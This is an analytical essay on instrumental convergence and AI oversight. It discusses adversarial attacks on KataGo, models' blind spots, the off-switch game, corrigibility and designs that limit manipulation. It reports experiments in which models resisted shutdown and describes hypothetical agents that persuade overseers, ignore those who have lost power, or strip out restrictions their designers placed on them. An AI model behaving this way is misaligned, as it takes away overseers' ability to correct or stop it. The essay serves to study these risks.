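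Some philosophers deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, which an agent violates when it has a goal but fails to take a means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal does not violate means-rationality.

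This argument works well for a goal that simply lapses, but it is less convincing when the agent chooses the change beforehand. Suppose the robot must decide at noon whether to install an edit that will give it a new goal at one o'clock. At noon it still wants prompt deliveries and can predict that the edit will lead to fewer of them, so the edit scores badly in the expected utility model, just as a slow road would. After one o'clock the robot is not failing any goal it has, but installing the edit was still a poor way to achieve the goal it had at noon.

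If Southan, Ward and Semler are right that an agent need not preserve its goals, the agent has less reason to check that an edit leaves them intact, and Omohundro loses one of his reasons for expecting careful self-study. The agent may then be free to drop a goal, but that does not give it a reason to look for faults in its goals, such as a goal its designers did not mean to give it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

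A system that is far better than any human at its task can still have exploitable errors. KataGo, the leading open-source program for the board game Go, is a well-documented case. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. The program improves on these outputs by searching through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move.

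Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of the program. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked that strategy and trained another attacker, which found what they call the cyclic attack.

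In a cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. A human player could easily deal with the danger. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is lost.

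The attacker won all 1,048 of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97 per cent. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Amateurs can beat this attacker, because it has learned very little about Go except how to exploit KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot an enormous head start of nine stones.

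### Why self-play never exposed the weakness

KataGo learned by playing against itself, but it remained weak at handling ring-shaped groups of stones even though each side was always trying to beat the other. KataGo's developer explained why in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of later experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI. These groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data about them, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to make up for this. Rings also vary enormously in size, in the empty points they enclose and in the condition of the stones inside them.

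Self-play can also conceal a mistake that both sides share. A side can only discover that a ring is in danger if the other side attacks it. But both sides use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so an attack is unlikely. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also name self-play as a likely cause, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

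Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, which they call the gift attack. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids a player from repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture, and the attacker rescues a group that had seemed dead. Information about the rule is one of the network's inputs, but KataGo's developer examined its predictions in these positions and found that changing the rule did not affect them.

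He suggests that the network overgeneralised because the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions. Under rational inattention, an agent should ignore distinctions that almost never affect a decision, so KataGo's error looks like a reasonable simplification. The gift attacker seeks out the rare positions where this simplification loses the game. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

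### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original attacker eventually stopped winning, but researchers could retrain it to find new versions of the attack. The results below come from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Cyclic attacker's win rate |
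|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rates show that KataGo remained vulnerable after more than a year of training on the kind of position that had defeated it. They don't show that the defence was getting worse, because they also depend on how much effort went into the attack, and each of the later networks faced an attacker retrained to beat it.

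Early in this effort, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, observed that the network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. The network first has to learn to recognise that a ring is lost when the opponent is about to capture it, then to recognise the loss a few moves earlier, and so on. An attacker can win by making the loss inevitable before the network can recognise it.

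Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic defence. They trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker from outside the series, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended version, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made some attacks much harder.

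Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network was at fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore have trouble recognising a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attacker still won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs recognised ring patterns better. Tseng and colleagues describe similar work on a hybrid network that was more robust than a convolutional one but still vulnerable.

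In summer 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but a network that reads ordinary fights better may still lose to an opponent trained to find its mistakes. Only a new attack on these networks could show whether the weakness is gone.

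Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He had a two-stone head start and does not appear to have used a cyclic attack, so his win is evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play and does not settle this question either.

### From harmless to harmful

KataGo's weakness was practically harmless for years. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. KataGo then began to lose almost every game against one opponent, although its network had not changed. Suppose the weakness decides one ordinary game in 10,000. If the attacker then plays in one game in every 100 and wins 97 per cent of them, the weakness decides nearly a hundred times as many games.

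If KataGo's goal is to beat any opponent at Go, the blind spot is now harmful. But the network learned to predict the winners of self-play games, where the attacker never appears, so the weakness still barely reduces its accuracy at that task. Developers who train a system on one measure but care about another can therefore overlook a disastrous flaw because it barely affects the measure they train on.

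KataGo did not choose what to study, so its defeat is not a direct test of the convergence argument. An agent that directed its own learning might have tested its judgement of ring-shaped groups. But it would first have needed some reason to doubt that judgement, and an estimate above 99 per cent would have given it very little reason to do so.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Strong language models occasionally make mistakes that seem strange given their achievements. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if people could easily answer it, a leading model's failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They expanded each selected question into a family of four closely related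 ones and tested 18 models on the resulting 544 questions.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family at least once over repeated tries. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants, the five averaged only 85.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

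These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions, because every family began with a question some model had already failed. Still, small error rates add up in long tasks. If an AI gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 16 steps without a mistake only 61 per cent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues blame models' occasional failures on simple problems on the way developers evaluate them. Most tests reward solving harder problems and hide these failures, so developers guided by the scores have little incentive to remove the last few errors.

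Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Other tests suggest that models make some visual errors repeatedly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 items. Before it added the newer GPT-6 Astra, every model had failed the same 461 items on all three attempts. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models available that July solved 9 of 85 puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96 per cent.

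### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if it assigns lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. An accurate estimate of its overall error rate is not enough. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and assigns 97 per cent confidence to each. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but a person with time to check 100 answers would find only about three of the mistakes. If the model had assigned lower confidence to its wrong answers than to any of the right ones, the same person could have found all 30 by checking the lowest-confidence answers first.

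Models can fail even at the easier task of matching their confidence to their overall accuracy. Calibration error is, roughly, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In results published in January 2026, most of the models tested on 2,500 expert-level academic questions had calibration errors above 70 per cent. A model that claimed 90 per cent confidence and was right 15 per cent of the time would have an error of 75 per cent. The questions were exceptionally difficult and the models are no longer the newest, so the figure is a poor guide to how well current models judge their own accuracy on familiar work.

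KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is also a prediction of its own success. The attacker seeks out positions where this estimate is wrong, so the estimate fails when a warning would be most useful. In the same games, the estimates from the attacker's network were less confident and changed much more slowly, although the attacker is a far worse player.

A model can detect some of its errors without knowing the right answers by answering the same question several times. If its answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. The best models on *Humanity's First Exam* are good candidates for this method because they could solve every family of questions on some tries. But a model that misreads a picture the same way every time will give consistent answers and seem reliable.

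Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly solved different puzzles, so one could sometimes have corrected another, if someone knew which to trust. In *HumanSightBench*, all eight models failed the same 461 items, so none could have corrected another on those.

### Why self-repair is difficult from within

An agent that looks for its own flaws has to use its own faculties, which may share those flaws. Suppose an AI has made 100 errors in reading building plans. Half are careless slips, and half come from misunderstanding one symbol. When it reviews its work, it catches 80 per cent of the slips but misunderstands the symbol again, so it finds 40 errors. If it has learned from past tests on slips that its reviews catch 80 per cent of errors, it will conclude that it made 50 errors and 10 remain, when 60 actually remain.

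More thinking may not solve the problem. KataGo's search relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches, so a longer search can repeat the same error many times before it reaches the capture. This is why search reduced the attacker's success without eliminating it. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. A model that has misread a picture may make no mistakes in its reasoning and still be wrong, because it started from a wrong description.

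The same difficulty affects which flaws an agent chooses to investigate. Like the dam builder that was certain about the rock, a delivery robot that is sure it can recognise false diversion signs will see no point in testing whether it can.

Self-improvement can also make an agent's knowledge of its flaws outdated. Wang and colleagues tested their attackers on KataGo networks from several stages of training. The attack that won every game against the 2022 network without search did not transfer to a much earlier network, and an attack on the earlier network did not work well on the 2022 one. Different stages seem to have had different weaknesses, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would have to keep checking itself for flaws.

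Omohundro could reply that a self-improving AI would train attackers against copies of itself, as Tseng and colleagues did for KataGo. This is probably the best method, and successive versions of KataGo did learn to beat the attackers they trained against. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. An agent that weighed this computation against the benefit might stop long before it had fixed all its weaknesses, especially if it thought an attack unlikely.

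This method is also easier in Go than elsewhere, because the rules determine who has won regardless of what KataGo's network estimates. An AI that tried to deceive its own visual system would need an independent way to tell what was in the picture. If it relied on the same visual system, it would record a successful attack as a failure.

### Asking an AI about its defects

If an honest AI gets clear feedback on its work and says that it has looked for defects and found none, this is good evidence that it makes no frequent errors, because it had a strong reason to look for them and plenty of data to find them in.

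An AI's track record is much weaker evidence about rare errors than about common ones, so developers should ask how many relevant cases the AI has met. If a delivery robot has dealt with 50 independent floods without a mistake, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 6 per cent of similar floods, whereas two successes would be almost no evidence that it is reliable.

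An AI's assurance that it has no exploitable errors is very weak evidence, because attackers look for the situations in which its judgement is wrong. Developers need the system to be attacked by people who did not help build it and who gain by succeeding. They also need to repeat the attacks after each important update, since a defence that stops one attacker may not stop the next.

An AI's report on flaws in its goal can be honest but useless to its designers, because the AI judges flaws by that same goal. If they ask the delivery robot whether it has any defects, it could correctly answer that stolen parcels are not a problem by its own goal. The designers would learn more by asking what it does, such as how often it leaves a parcel when nobody is home, and judging the answer themselves. The robot may not know, though, because its goal gives it no reason to notice whether anybody came to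 the door. A language model might mention the thefts without being asked, since its training on human writing has taught it that people expect to receive their parcels. Designers who can't count on that should make the robot record who receives each parcel, even though the record won't help it deliver on time.

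## What an agent needs to know about its overseers' intentions

An AI's overseers are the people who can correct it, retrain it or switch it off. An agent is less likely to neglect them than to neglect human values in general or its own flaws, because overseers can affect whether it achieves almost any goal that takes time.

Suppose the delivery robot expects to make 10,000 deliveries a year for ten years. If its developers switch it off at the start, it makes none of those 100,000 deliveries, so anything that raises the chance of this shutdown by one percentage point lowers the number of deliveries it can expect to make by 1,000. The robot's goal ignores stolen parcels, but if the developers might scrap it because of the thefts, it needs to know that the developers care about them.

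An AI can ignore its overseers if it will finish its only task before anyone could interrupt it, or if a shutdown would not hinder its goal.

An agent has reason to learn what its overseers intend even if it would not resist them, because an agent that wants to obey also does better if it knows what they will ask for. The claim that an agent would resist requires stronger assumptions. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and that a goal of respecting people's preferences could outweigh its reasons to stay in operation.

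### Predicting overseers and understanding them

An agent may be able to predict what its overseers will do without understanding what they are trying to achieve or why. The instrumental convergence argument often requires only that the agent can make such predictions.

Suppose Ines manages a warehouse and switches off any robot that carries more than 20 kilograms on the stairs. A robot that has noticed this pattern can stay under the limit for years without knowing her reason for it. Then it has to move a 15-kilogram pane of glass, and taking the stairs instead of the lift would save enough time for 4 extra deliveries. If Ines set the limit to protect the robots' motors, she won't mind. If she set it because a falling load could hurt somebody, she will switch the robot off for the day, and it will make 20 fewer deliveries than if it had taken the lift. If the two reasons are equally likely,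 taking the stairs would lose the robot 8 deliveries on average, so it takes the lift. Learning her reason first would gain it 2 deliveries on average, because half the time it could take the stairs and make 4 more.

So an agent can rely on its overseers' past behaviour while new cases resemble old ones, and it benefits from knowing their reasons when they don't. But the robot could also gain those 2 deliveries by asking Ines whether it may carry the glass upstairs, without learning her reason. An agent therefore has less need to understand overseers who answer questions promptly, just as it needs less knowledge of its own when it can get reliable expert advice.

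An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, suggests that some apparent resistance to shutdown occurs because models don't know what their overseers want. They gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

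The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and much of their behaviour seems to have depended on which instruction they took to be more important. This is evidence about models following instructions rather than an agent with a settled goal of its own. Current models can often tell when somebody is testing them, so they already know something about their overseers' purposes.

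### When overseers can no longer affect the outcome

Knowledge of overseers becomes less valuable to an agent as the overseers lose power, as does knowledge of the villagers who might blockade the dam's access road. If somebody restarts the robot within minutes, so that a shutdown leaves it only 2 deliveries worse off, knowing Ines's reason is worth 1 delivery instead of 2. If she can no longer switch the robot off at all, knowing her reason is worth nothing.

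Overseers can lose their influence without anybody intending it. A company may come to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off is no longer practical, or the system may work so fast that nobody reviews its decisions in time. An agent that expects its overseers to lose their influence within a year has a reason to predict what they will do during that year. Afterwards it could let its knowledge of them go out of date without hindering its own goal.

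An agent whose goal refers to its overseers' intentions needs to know those intentions however weak the overseers become, while an agent with a different goal may need to know them only while the overseers have power. An agent's good knowledge of overseers who are still powerful is therefore poor evidence that it would keep learning what they want after they had lost control.

### The off-switch game

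*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action would be for them.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve whenever the value is positive. There is a 60 per cent chance of this, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, Rob does nothing and the value is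 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

The table compares this case with two in which Rob is more confident. In the last column, Rob obeys every answer as it hears it, but mishears 5 per cent of them, taking "yes" for "no" or "no" for "yes".

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value to Alice | Book at once | Ask and obey | Ask and obey, mishearing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 |
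| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 |
| Certainly 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 |

When Rob is uncertain, he has a strong reason to let Alice decide, because a refusal is evidence that the booking would have been bad for her. When he is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, asking gains only 0.5. When he is certain, asking gains nothing, and any chance that she refuses by mistake makes it worse than booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants should wait for that person only if the person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

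Greater confidence also means that fewer misheard answers are enough to remove Rob's reason to defer to Alice. In the table's first case, asking is the better choice until Rob mishears about 31 per cent of her answers. In the second, the threshold is about 1.2 per cent.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which says that free information never lowers expected utility, because the theorem covers hearing Alice's answer, not obeying it. If Rob mishears 5 per cent of answers and starts out 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, it should still expect the booking to be worth about 11 after hearing "no". If Rob is free to decide after listening, it will therefore ask her permission and then book the hotel even if it hears "no".

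The game also shows that predicting an overseer's decisions is not enough to give an agent a reason to defer. Suppose Rob knows that Alice approves 60 per cent of its proposals but thinks her approval has nothing to do with how good they are. In the first case, waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than booking at once. Rob still expects Alice to say yes just as often, but it has lost its reason to defer because it no longer treats her answer as evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch of this kind to a lightning strike, which can stop a robot without giving it any information about its plan.

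Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. They also found that making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants makes it defer more readily but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

An agent's uncertainty can also disappear as it learns. Each fact Rob discovers about Alice's tastes tends to move it down the table, towards certainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what the person wants. If Rob could learn this another way, it might prefer to do so and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on which sources of information an agent has, as well as on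 how well it judges its own uncertainty. An agent has more reason to study its overseers than almost anyone else, and what it learns can therefore weaken its reason to defer to them.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

An agent's uncertainty does not help if it is about the wrong thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an AI that tries to maximise what people value and learns about it from their instructions. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to people, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The AI does not know which, so an instruction from somebody who does is valuable to it.

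Carey then gives the AI a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its code, a plus where there should be a minus. The faulty version calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still unsure what people want, but it prefers the risky action in both cases. It therefore assigns no value to people's instructions, because none of them could change its choice.

In 5 per cent of cases the AI is faulty and the risky action is a disaster. These cases reduce people's average gain by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that people could gain at best, so people lose on average. Telling the faulty AI to shut down doesn't help, because it has no reason to obey. If the designers force it to shut down on command, whatever it believes, people can average 0.9. They ask for the safe action, which is worth 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the AI works properly, and they shut down the faulty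 version. But even a forced shutdown fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

A wrong sign is an extreme mistake, but Carey argues that wrong starting beliefs can cause the same problem. The theorems about deference assume that the agent has correctly described everything people might want, and designers need an off switch most when that assumption is false.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes a different assumption, that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its example, an AI helps someone delete files. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI's program works on one of the two, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

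| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs every old program without asking and waits only when it has a new one. This holds even though the AI wants exactly what the person wants and the person reasons perfectly. If the AI could tell the person which program it had, the person could make every decision and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the AI defer less in the best arrangement. They also prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

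Thorstad is more optimistic about what a request to shut down can achieve. A theorem by Elliott Thornley gives conditions under which an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, an urgent request to stop should make an agent think it more likely that continuing would be catastrophic.

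This is a good reply for an agent that wants to avoid the catastrophe but has overlooked the danger. It doesn't help with Carey's faulty AI, which would count the disaster as a success. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without being so indifferent to people that it ignores an emphatic warning. That may be true of most agents, but it is a claim about their goals that doesn't follow from instrumental convergence.

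### Designing an agent that cannot model people closely

Some proposals would stop an AI from understanding its overseers well enough to manipulate them. *Behaviorist genie*, an article in Arbital (an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed), describes an AI that is allowed to model minds only in simple, approved ways but could still be extremely good with machines and materials. The restriction is also meant to prevent the AI from simulating people in enough detail that the simulations could suffer, and to make self-improvement harder.

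To enforce a ban on modelling people, designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a person or anything that people partly influence. The second group includes traffic, electricity demand and the price of steel, so a strict ban would leave the AI ignorant of much besides people's minds.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers the more general idea of an AI that does not model some part of reality and does not want to. His example is an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. He suspects it would build something that did the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one. For instance, if you keep a freezer there, an AI that predicts your electricity bill might learn that the house uses an extra 60 watts day and night. It would then know most of what matters about the freezer without representing a freezer.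 Similarly, a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

The warehouse robot would have the same reason to fill the gap. Without a concept of Ines, it could still learn that robots tend to stop working after they carry heavy loads on the stairs. This substitute would serve the robot's goal in familiar cases but would not help it decide what to do with the glass, so the robot would still gain from knowing more. Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion might only have to be good enough for its purpose, and a robot with this crude substitute would indeed be a poor manipulator.

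A capable agent might also notice the restriction and remove it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, an online essay, describes an imaginary AI that finds it cannot think about alien superintelligences. The AI guesses that its well-meaning creators put the block there, but removes it because it cannot rule out that somebody hostile did. The essay states that this is a single imagined case. In a simpler version of the worry, an agent that can examine itself finds that a gap in its knowledge is reducing its deliveries. Under the convergence argument, it then has a reason to close the gap.

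One commenter on Arbital's proposal doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must have a deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble in another way.

### Removing subjects from training data

Developers can also try to keep knowledge out of a model from the beginning. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use the information when it was in a prompt.

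This last result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a model ignorant of its overseers. Users rarely include virology in their instructions, but an AI can learn something about the people who wrote them from every instruction, correction and complaint. Text about people is also much harder to isolate than text about viruses. Even if a developer removed every psychology textbook, the model would still learn from novels, news and everyday arguments what makes people angry and what reassures them.

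*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the case for building advanced AI without models of people, suggests the more thorough approach of training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world. Such an AI seems much less likely to acquire a model of people than one that learns from human writing and video. The essay notes that the tasks people choose would still carry some information about them. An AI asked for a city transport system could infer that its designers need to travel, and it could learn something about a puzzle's creator from the puzzle.

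Filtering training data changes what a model initially knows, but not its goals. A model that only answers questions might never look for the missing information, but a long-running agent whose overseers can end its work would have a reason to. Its daily contact with those overseers would also give it opportunities to learn about them.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Another approach lets an agent know about people but designs its goal so that it gains nothing by changing them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the idea with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, which affects the best choice but is beyond the lecturer's control. There is also an incentive to influence attendance,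 because the decision affects attendance, which in turn affects the results.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to test whether a fact is worth knowing, and show how to find incentives to influence something or respond to it in the same diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. It can have an incentive to respond to something only if a chain runs from that thing to an observation that is useful for the decision. Designers want an AI to respond to its overseers' instructions without trying to influence which instructions they give.

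Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It can earn more by making users' opinions more extreme if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate, fixed model predicts from users' original opinions. The system would then gain nothing by changing those opinions, but it would still have a reason to learn what users originally liked, which it needs to know to be useful.

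*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this method. In one of its examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the agent's reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it is still allowed to respond to where the person is.

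The same calculation can remove a reason to manipulate overseers. Suppose a robot would make 100 deliveries if nobody switched it off, and its overseers have a 50 per cent chance of switching it off before it makes any. It could spend time persuading them not to, which would reduce its deliveries to 95 but remove the risk. An ordinary agent would choose persuasion, because it expects 95 deliveries with it and an average of 50 without it. If the designers fix the chance of a shutdown in the robot's calculation at 50 per cent whatever the robot does, persuasion scores 47.5 and not trying it scores 50. The robot then has no reason to try persuasion or to learn which arguments would work.

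But this also removes a useful restraint. Suppose a reckless plan would yield 110 deliveries and make a shutdown almost certain. With the chance of shutdown fixed at 50 per cent, the plan scores 55, so the robot prefers it to the safe one. Since the robot no longer takes its overseers' disapproval into account, they must be able to stop it in practice.

Designers using this method also need a forecast of what people would have done without the agent's influence, so someone must still model the people even if the agent does not. An agent can also change people without any reason to. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their tastes shifted even when the system chose topics at random. The new objective slowed this drift but did not stop it.

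Thornley's own proposal would make an agent neutral about how long it runs. The agent would prefer one outcome to another only if both lasted equally long. *The Veto Variable* observes that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal, so its willingness to shut down would not disappear as it learned more about people.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality can lead an agent to give up large rewards. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button about half the time, even if the longer game offers far more coins. But if somebody else decided how long the game would last, the agent would benefit from knowing in advance, because the best coins to collect in two moves may not be the best in five. A neutral agent can therefore have a reason to predict a shutdown without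 a reason to prevent or cause it.

### Less manipulation and less help

Withholding knowledge from an agent protects people only until the agent learns more. Designers can instead remove the agent's reason to manipulate people, but if they make a mistake in its objective, the agent already has the knowledge it needs to do harm.

Ignorance also makes an agent worse at following instructions. Suppose a hospital robot is lowering a patient into a chair when a nurse shouts "Stop!" because the chair is about to roll away. A robot with a coarse model of people might freeze or let go, while one that understands the nurse would hold the patient safely and wait. But the same understanding also makes it easier for the robot to decide that people don't really mean the orders it finds inconvenient. This is an argument for a shutdown command, used once the patient is safe, that is simple enough to need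 no interpretation, as in Carey's forced shutdown.

An AI's work also becomes harder for overseers to check when the AI understands them well. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of people testing an AI's design for a city's transport system. If the AI knows what people find convincing, its design may win their approval without being good. If the AI lacks that knowledge, an impressive design is better evidence that the system will work well. But somebody would first have to tell the AI, in terms that don't depend on understanding people, everything a good transport system has to take into account, including that passengers dislike waiting in the rain and that some of them cannot climb stairs.
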